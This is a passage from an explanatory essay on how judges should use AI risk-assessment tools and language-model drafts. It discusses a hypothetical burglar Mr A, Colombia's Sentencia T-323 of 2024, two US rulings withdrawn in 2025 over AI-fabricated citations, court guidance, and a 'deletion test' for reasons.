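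| What the judge learns | Did the tool count it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mr A has a job and is in treatment | Yes | No further change to the forecast |
| He lost the job last week | It counted him as working | Correct the form, which raises his score to 8 |
| A reliable mentor sees him every week | No | May lower the forecast |
| He has credibly threatened the shopkeeper | No | May raise the risk of violence, which the tool does not measure separately |
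| Prison would end his job and treatment | No, because it does not predict the effects of a sentence | A reason to consider a community sentence, whatever the forecast |

The last row gives a reason to reject the recommendation without disputing the prediction. The judge might accept that 40 of every 100 people like Mr A are arrested again and still think that prison would make matters worse, or that the burglary does not deserve it. The judge can properly consider Mr A's job here, because the question is now how the sentence would affect it, not how likely he is to be arrested again.

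Other things being equal, a judge needs stronger new information to depart from the recommendation when the case is further from the cut-off. Mr A has 6 points, the lowest score at which the tool recommends custody, so a small reduction in his risk could reasonably change the outcome. For someone with 10 points, one helpful mentor would seldom be enough to change it.

The judge should apply the same standard to evidence that raises the estimate of risk as to evidence that lowers it. Fear of a newspaper story makes weak evidence of danger seem stronger than equally weak evidence of reform. If the judge would want the mentor to testify in court before lowering Mr A's estimated risk, an unsupported remark that Mr A "seems the type to escalate" should not be enough to raise it.

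## Can the judge justify the outcome in reasons of their own?

Whether or not a judge follows an AI recommendation, the judge still has to explain the outcome to the people it affects. Courts in most countries must give reasons for important decisions, though a minor procedural ruling may need only a line. In US federal courts, for example, a statute requires the judge to state in open court the reasons for each criminal sentence.

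The English Court of Appeal explained the purpose of this duty in *Flannery v. Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999). The buyers of a flat had sued its valuers for missing signs of structural movement. Both sides called experts, and the trial judge preferred the valuers' experts without saying why. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It thought the losing side should know why it had lost, and that without reasons nobody could tell whether the judge had made a mistake worth appealing. It added that having to give reasons concentrates the judge's mind, so the decision is more likely to fit the evidence.

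A judge who writes only "I accept the tool's recommendation" repeats the mistake in *Flannery*. If the judge tells Mr A that he is going to prison because of his two earlier convictions, his lawyer can appeal on the ground that one of them is his cousin's. The lawyer has much less to challenge if the judge says only that the tool recommended prison. In that case, the judge may also never have asked whether those convictions justify prison.

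### Why a prediction is not enough

Suppose a program could predict a judge's decisions with 95% accuracy. The judge still could not dismiss an appeal on the ground that she was 95% likely to dismiss it, because even a correct prediction gives the losing side no reason to accept the result.

A forecast about Mr A is closer to a reason, because some laws make risk relevant to the sentence. To get from the forecast to prison, however, the judge needs three premises:

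1. The law allows custody to prevent this kind of harm at this level of risk.
2. Mr A poses that risk.
3. Custody would reduce the risk enough, compared with the alternatives, to justify what it does to him.

The forecast helps only with the second. If the reasons set out all three, Mr A's lawyer can dispute any of them. If they go straight from "high risk" to "custody", the lawyer has to guess what the judge thought about the first and third.

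A judge can cite past sentences in similar cases as their own reason for the outcome, but only if the judge says which features the cases share.

### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can supply all three premises in good prose and, as Suttle and Lillis found, can produce arguments for either side. Suppose a model drafts a decision sending Mr A to prison for 18 months. The judge checks every fact and citation, finds nothing wrong and signs it. If the clerk had asked the model for reasons supporting a community sentence, that draft might also have been free of errors, since the law may permit both outcomes. Either the clerk's instruction or the model therefore determined Mr A's sentence, and the judge approved it after a check that both drafts might have passed.

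Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify the result they had in mind and couldn't. They may then change the result. Drafting with a language model weakens this check, because the model can write an opinion supporting almost any result.

The best reply is that judges have always worked somewhat like this. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted in 1929 that he waited for a hunch about a case and then wrote an opinion to support it. Many judges also sign opinions that a law clerk drafted. If the public accepts reasons written after the decision or by someone else, it seems inconsistent to object when a machine writes them.

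The point about hunches holds only for judges who hear the evidence and form a view before they see the draft. They have already decided, and could reasonably get help with the wording. Even so, they should write the main reasons themselves, because that is when they are most likely to discover that a hunch is bad.

The comparison with clerks is harder to answer. A clerk usually drafts after the judge has indicated the outcome, and may object if the reasons don't support it. A judge who wonders why the draft barely mentions Mr A's clinic can ask the clerk, who will probably remember. A model can also generate an explanation, but the studies described earlier show that it may not match what produced the text. Still, these are differences of degree. A judge who signs a clerk's draft without thinking about the case has not justified the outcome either, so the comparison supports supervising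 clerks more than it supports trusting models.

### The Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT

*Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, from Colombia's Constitutional Court, is the fullest judicial treatment of this problem. The case concerned a young boy with autism, whom the court gave the pseudonym Emilio. His mother, a single parent in extreme poverty, wanted his health insurer to waive his therapy fees and pay for his transport to the sessions. She brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. A municipal judge largely ruled in her favour, and the insurer appealed.

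The appeal judge upheld the ruling on 30 January 2023. His judgment stated his view of the case, the constitutional provisions that applied and a 2016 precedent with very similar facts. It then found that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. Only after that did he announce that he would use artificial intelligence to extend his arguments. He put four questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and copied the questions and answers into the judgment:

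- Is an autistic child exempt from these fees for his therapy?
- Should courts grant *tutela* claims in such cases?
- Is charging the fee in such cases a barrier to healthcare?
- Has the Constitutional Court decided similar cases favourably?

The Constitutional Court chose to examine whether this had violated due process, including the right to have the legally competent judge decide the case. The appeal judge testified that he had made the decision himself and had used ChatGPT much as he might search a library catalogue.

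In August 2024, the court held that the judgment was valid. The judge had assessed the facts, applied the law and reached his decision before he consulted ChatGPT, so the system had not replaced him. But the court called his use of ChatGPT improper. He had copied an answer that attributed the fee exemption to a 2015 law that did not contain it, although his judgment said he had checked the information. His disclosure was also incomplete, because printing the questions and answers did not fully explain how he had used the system. The court's own tests had shown that ChatGPT's answers varied with the context it received, such as whether the person asking was a judge or a student. The judge did protect the boy's privacy by leaving out personal details.

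The court then said that a judge may ask a general-purpose system for descriptive information, such as what autism is or which sources to consult on the healthcare rights of autistic children, but must treat the answers as risky. It also said that a judge may not ask the system how to resolve the case. At least two of the four questions came close to asking this.

The court set out twelve criteria for future cases: transparency, responsibility, privacy, no substitution for human reasoning, careful verification, prevention of risks, equality, human control, ethical regulation, compliance with good practice, continuous monitoring, and suitability for the task. The fourth bears most directly on reasons. The court said a judge may not use AI in place of the human reasoning needed to interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give reasons and decide. It ordered Colombia's judicial council, the Consejo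 Superior de la Judicatura, to issue guidelines within four months and to circulate the judgment, which the council did through *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

The court's main distinction is a good one, but a judge could easily fake compliance with it. The court relied on the order of the judgment and on the judge's testimony. Another judge could ask ChatGPT first, adopt its answer, and then write the judgment in the approved order. There is little sign of that here, and the Constitutional Court agreed with the result, even widening the boy's right to transport. But readers generally can't tell from the order of the reasons when a judge reached a decision.

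### Two American rulings withdrawn in 2025

In the Colombian case, the judge at least knew that he was using ChatGPT, but in two American cases, AI-generated text reached the public record through the judges' staff.

On 30 June 2025, the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case against CorMedix. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Judge Julien Neals that defence lawyers had reported that the opinion attributed quotations to the defendants that they denied making. The opinion also misstated the outcomes of cited cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them.

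In his reply, Neals (2025) said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. The judge's office had a rule against using generative AI for research or drafting, but staff had been told of it only orally. He said an early draft had then gone onto the court's docket by mistake, before the usual reviews. He withdrew it, put his policy in writing and strengthened the reviews.

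The other ruling, on 20 July 2025, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. Grassley (2025) wrote to Judge Henry Wingate that the order reportedly named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the statute, and cited declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the case. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the docket. He too said an unreviewed early draft had gone out by mistake, and called this "a lapse in human oversight". A second clerk now reviews every draft before Wingate sees it, and staff attach printed copies of the cited cases to the final version.

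These are sensible precautions against false citations and wrong names. But both judges described the problem mainly as a failure of review, and neither explained in their letter how far they had worked out the result before the staff member used AI. A second clerk could confirm that all the cases are real without knowing whether the judge would have reached the same result from them.

Wingate also said the mistakes were not "errors in core legal reasoning". This is hard to accept without knowing more about how the order used the four declarations. A judge needs evidence to block a law even temporarily, and often gets it from declarations. If any finding in the order relied on a declaration that did not exist, the reasons for that finding were wrong too.

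Both judges removed the faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would cite them. Grassley wanted them restored to the docket to preserve a transparent history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A court could meet both concerns by leaving such a ruling on the docket, marked "withdrawn" on every page.

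### What the rules require of the judge

On 31 July 2025, shortly after both rulings, the American federal courts issued interim guidance on AI. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends checking all AI output independently and makes users accountable for their work. Judges should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom.

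In England and Wales, judges follow the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) still described as the latest version in November 2026. Judges are personally responsible for anything that appears in their name and must always read the underlying documents. The guidance accepts AI for summaries, with care, but does not recommend it for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That objection may weaken as the systems improve, but judges would still be personally responsible even if a chatbot's reasoning were excellent.

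The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued in October, adds that AI will support judicial decision-making without replacing it. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), the statement bars AI tools from determining the outcome of a case or displacing "judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". The responsible judge must also review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. The first rule is more demanding, because a judge could review, verify and approve the model's draft for Mr A without doing any of the reasoning.

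Sir Colin Birss, the judge who leads on AI in England and Wales, has described a safer way to use it. In 2023, he had ChatGPT write part of a judgment that he was about to write himself. He "knew the answer", so he could tell whether ChatGPT's was acceptable. In South Africa, Judge Ingrid Opperman similarly distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance" in *FJL v. TGO*, as quoted in ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*.

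According to the preamble of the EU's AI Act, AI may support judges, but a human must still make the final decision. The Act's high-risk category, described earlier, does not include purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments. A system that only prepares material for a judge's assessment may also fall outside it, unless the system profiles people. That exception could cover software that summarises the parties' submissions, even though a lopsided summary can imply an outcome.

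Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Courts that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties will apply to systems used in courts only from 2 December 2027, because of the postponement described earlier.

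These duties make it possible for a judge to reject the output. That is necessary, but it doesn't ensure that judges who accept the output have a reason for doing so. National law on giving reasons still has to ensure that they do.

### The deletion test

A judge can check this by adding one step to the procedure described earlier. After writing a provisional outcome with reasons and then reading the recommendation, the judge writes final reasons that would still support the outcome with every mention of the recommendation deleted.

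The deletion has to include anything borrowed from the system. If the reasons call Mr A "a high-risk offender" without mentioning the tool, that phrase should go too, unless other evidence supports it. So should the "long-standing addiction" that a language model added to his history. A judge shouldn't pass the test by concealing the recommendation. The parties still need to know about it, and the reasons can say that the judge considered it and what effect it had.

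A recommendation may rightly change the judge's mind, but the judge should then identify what made the difference. If the draft pointed to an appeal decision that the judge had overlooked, the judge can read that decision, invite the parties to comment and rely on it directly. The reasons would then still justify the outcome if any mention of the recommendation were deleted. If the judge can't find anything except the label or the proposed number, the judge should keep their provisional view.

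The Colombian judgment passes this test. Without the four questions and answers, it still contains the constitutional provisions, the 2016 precedent and the finding about the fees. Deleting the questions and answers would improve the judgment by removing the wrong law.

The test needs adjusting when the legal question is mainly about risk, as it is at many bail hearings. A well-validated estimate may be the best evidence available, and a judge who had to ignore it might resort to guessing. In such cases, the judge should delete the recommendation and the label but can keep the estimate as evidence, with its percentage and its limits. At sentencing, a judge bound by *Loomis* needs independent grounds, so should delete the whole score.

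A language model's draft needs a different approach, because the entire text is the recommendation. The judge can close the draft and write half a page explaining who wins and why, working from the file and their own notes. A judge who finds this difficult isn't ready to sign. Otherwise, the half-page becomes the core of the judgment, and the draft may still be useful for the history of the case or the list of undisputed facts.

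None of this will catch a judge who follows the label and then thinks up other reasons. Loomis's trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score, and nobody could check. A provisional note makes it harder for judges to deceive themselves about what changed their minds, but it doesn't let outsiders check, since judges rarely publish their notes.

### What the record should show

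Countries differ over how much a judge must disclose. The English guidance says judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The Corte Constitucional asks for much more, including how the system works, what data the judge used, why the judge needed AI and how the judge learned to use it. Repeating all this in every judgment would make the reasons hard to find, and the same court criticised the appeal judge for including unnecessary material.

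Most of the detail could go in a short note in the court file, open to both parties. The judge's reasons need only state the recommendation and whether the judge followed it.

| What the note should record | Mr A's case |
|---|---|
| The system and its version | The risk assessment tool, with the date of its manual and any local validation study |
| The inputs | The final score sheet, with the source of each answer and any corrections |
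| The output | 6 points, "high risk", custody |
| When the judge read it | After writing a provisional view |
| Any override, and why | Custody not followed, because the tool predicts arrest for any offence and not serious violence |

If the system is a language model, the note can include the instruction, list of documents and output that the parties received. It should also name whoever used the system. Neals's intern did not disclose using ChatGPT, so it would be useful to supplement a written policy with a form on which every clerk and intern reports any use of AI.

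The AI Act will require courts to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Since an appeal can easily take longer, the court should keep the note and the logs until the time for appeals has passed.

### Two sets of reasons for Mr A

Suppose that Mr A broke into a closed shop and took the day's takings. The sentencing range is 12 to 24 months in prison, but the judge must consider a community sentence for a burglar who is doing well in drug treatment. As before, the law allows custody for public protection only where there is a substantial risk of serious violence. The following passage is fluent and inadequate:

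> I have considered all the circumstances of this case with care. Mr A is a high-risk offender, and the assessment recommends custody. His record shows that earlier sentences have not deterred him. I am satisfied that only an immediate prison sentence will adequately protect the public. The sentence is 18 months.

Without the label and the recommendation, the judge's only reasons are the defendant's record and a general claim about protecting the public. Nothing in the passage suggests a risk of serious violence. The judge doesn't mention the defendant's treatment, explain why a community sentence wouldn't be enough, or give any reason for 18 months instead of 12. An appeal court couldn't tell whether the judge had considered these questions or forgotten them.

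The next passage is adequate:

> This burglary is serious enough for prison. Mr A planned it, it cost a small shop a day's income, and he has two earlier convictions. I cannot imprison him to protect the public, because I have no evidence of a substantial risk of serious violence. The shop was closed, he carried no weapon, and neither earlier offence involved violence. I must also consider his treatment. The clinic confirms that he has kept nine of ten appointments, and his employer confirms that he still has his job. Prison would end both. He may have begun treatment only because he was facing sentence, as the prosecutor says, but he has kept to it for months. I impose a two-year community sentence. He must stay in treatment and repay the shopkeeper from his wages. If he breaks these conditions, I can send him to prison. A risk assessment tool recommended custody. I have not followed it,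 because it predicts arrest for any offence and does not show a risk of serious violence.

Without the last paragraph, the rest would still explain Mr A's sentence. The prosecutor can see how the judge answered the argument about Mr A's motives and can appeal if the judge gave too little weight to his record. Mr A knows what he has to do to stay out of prison.

Another judge could write adequate reasons for prison on the same facts. They might say that a third conviction for planned burglary deserves 12 months even after credit for the treatment, and explain why a community sentence would not reflect the harm to the shopkeeper. Those reasons would support the sentence the tool recommended without relying on the recommendation.
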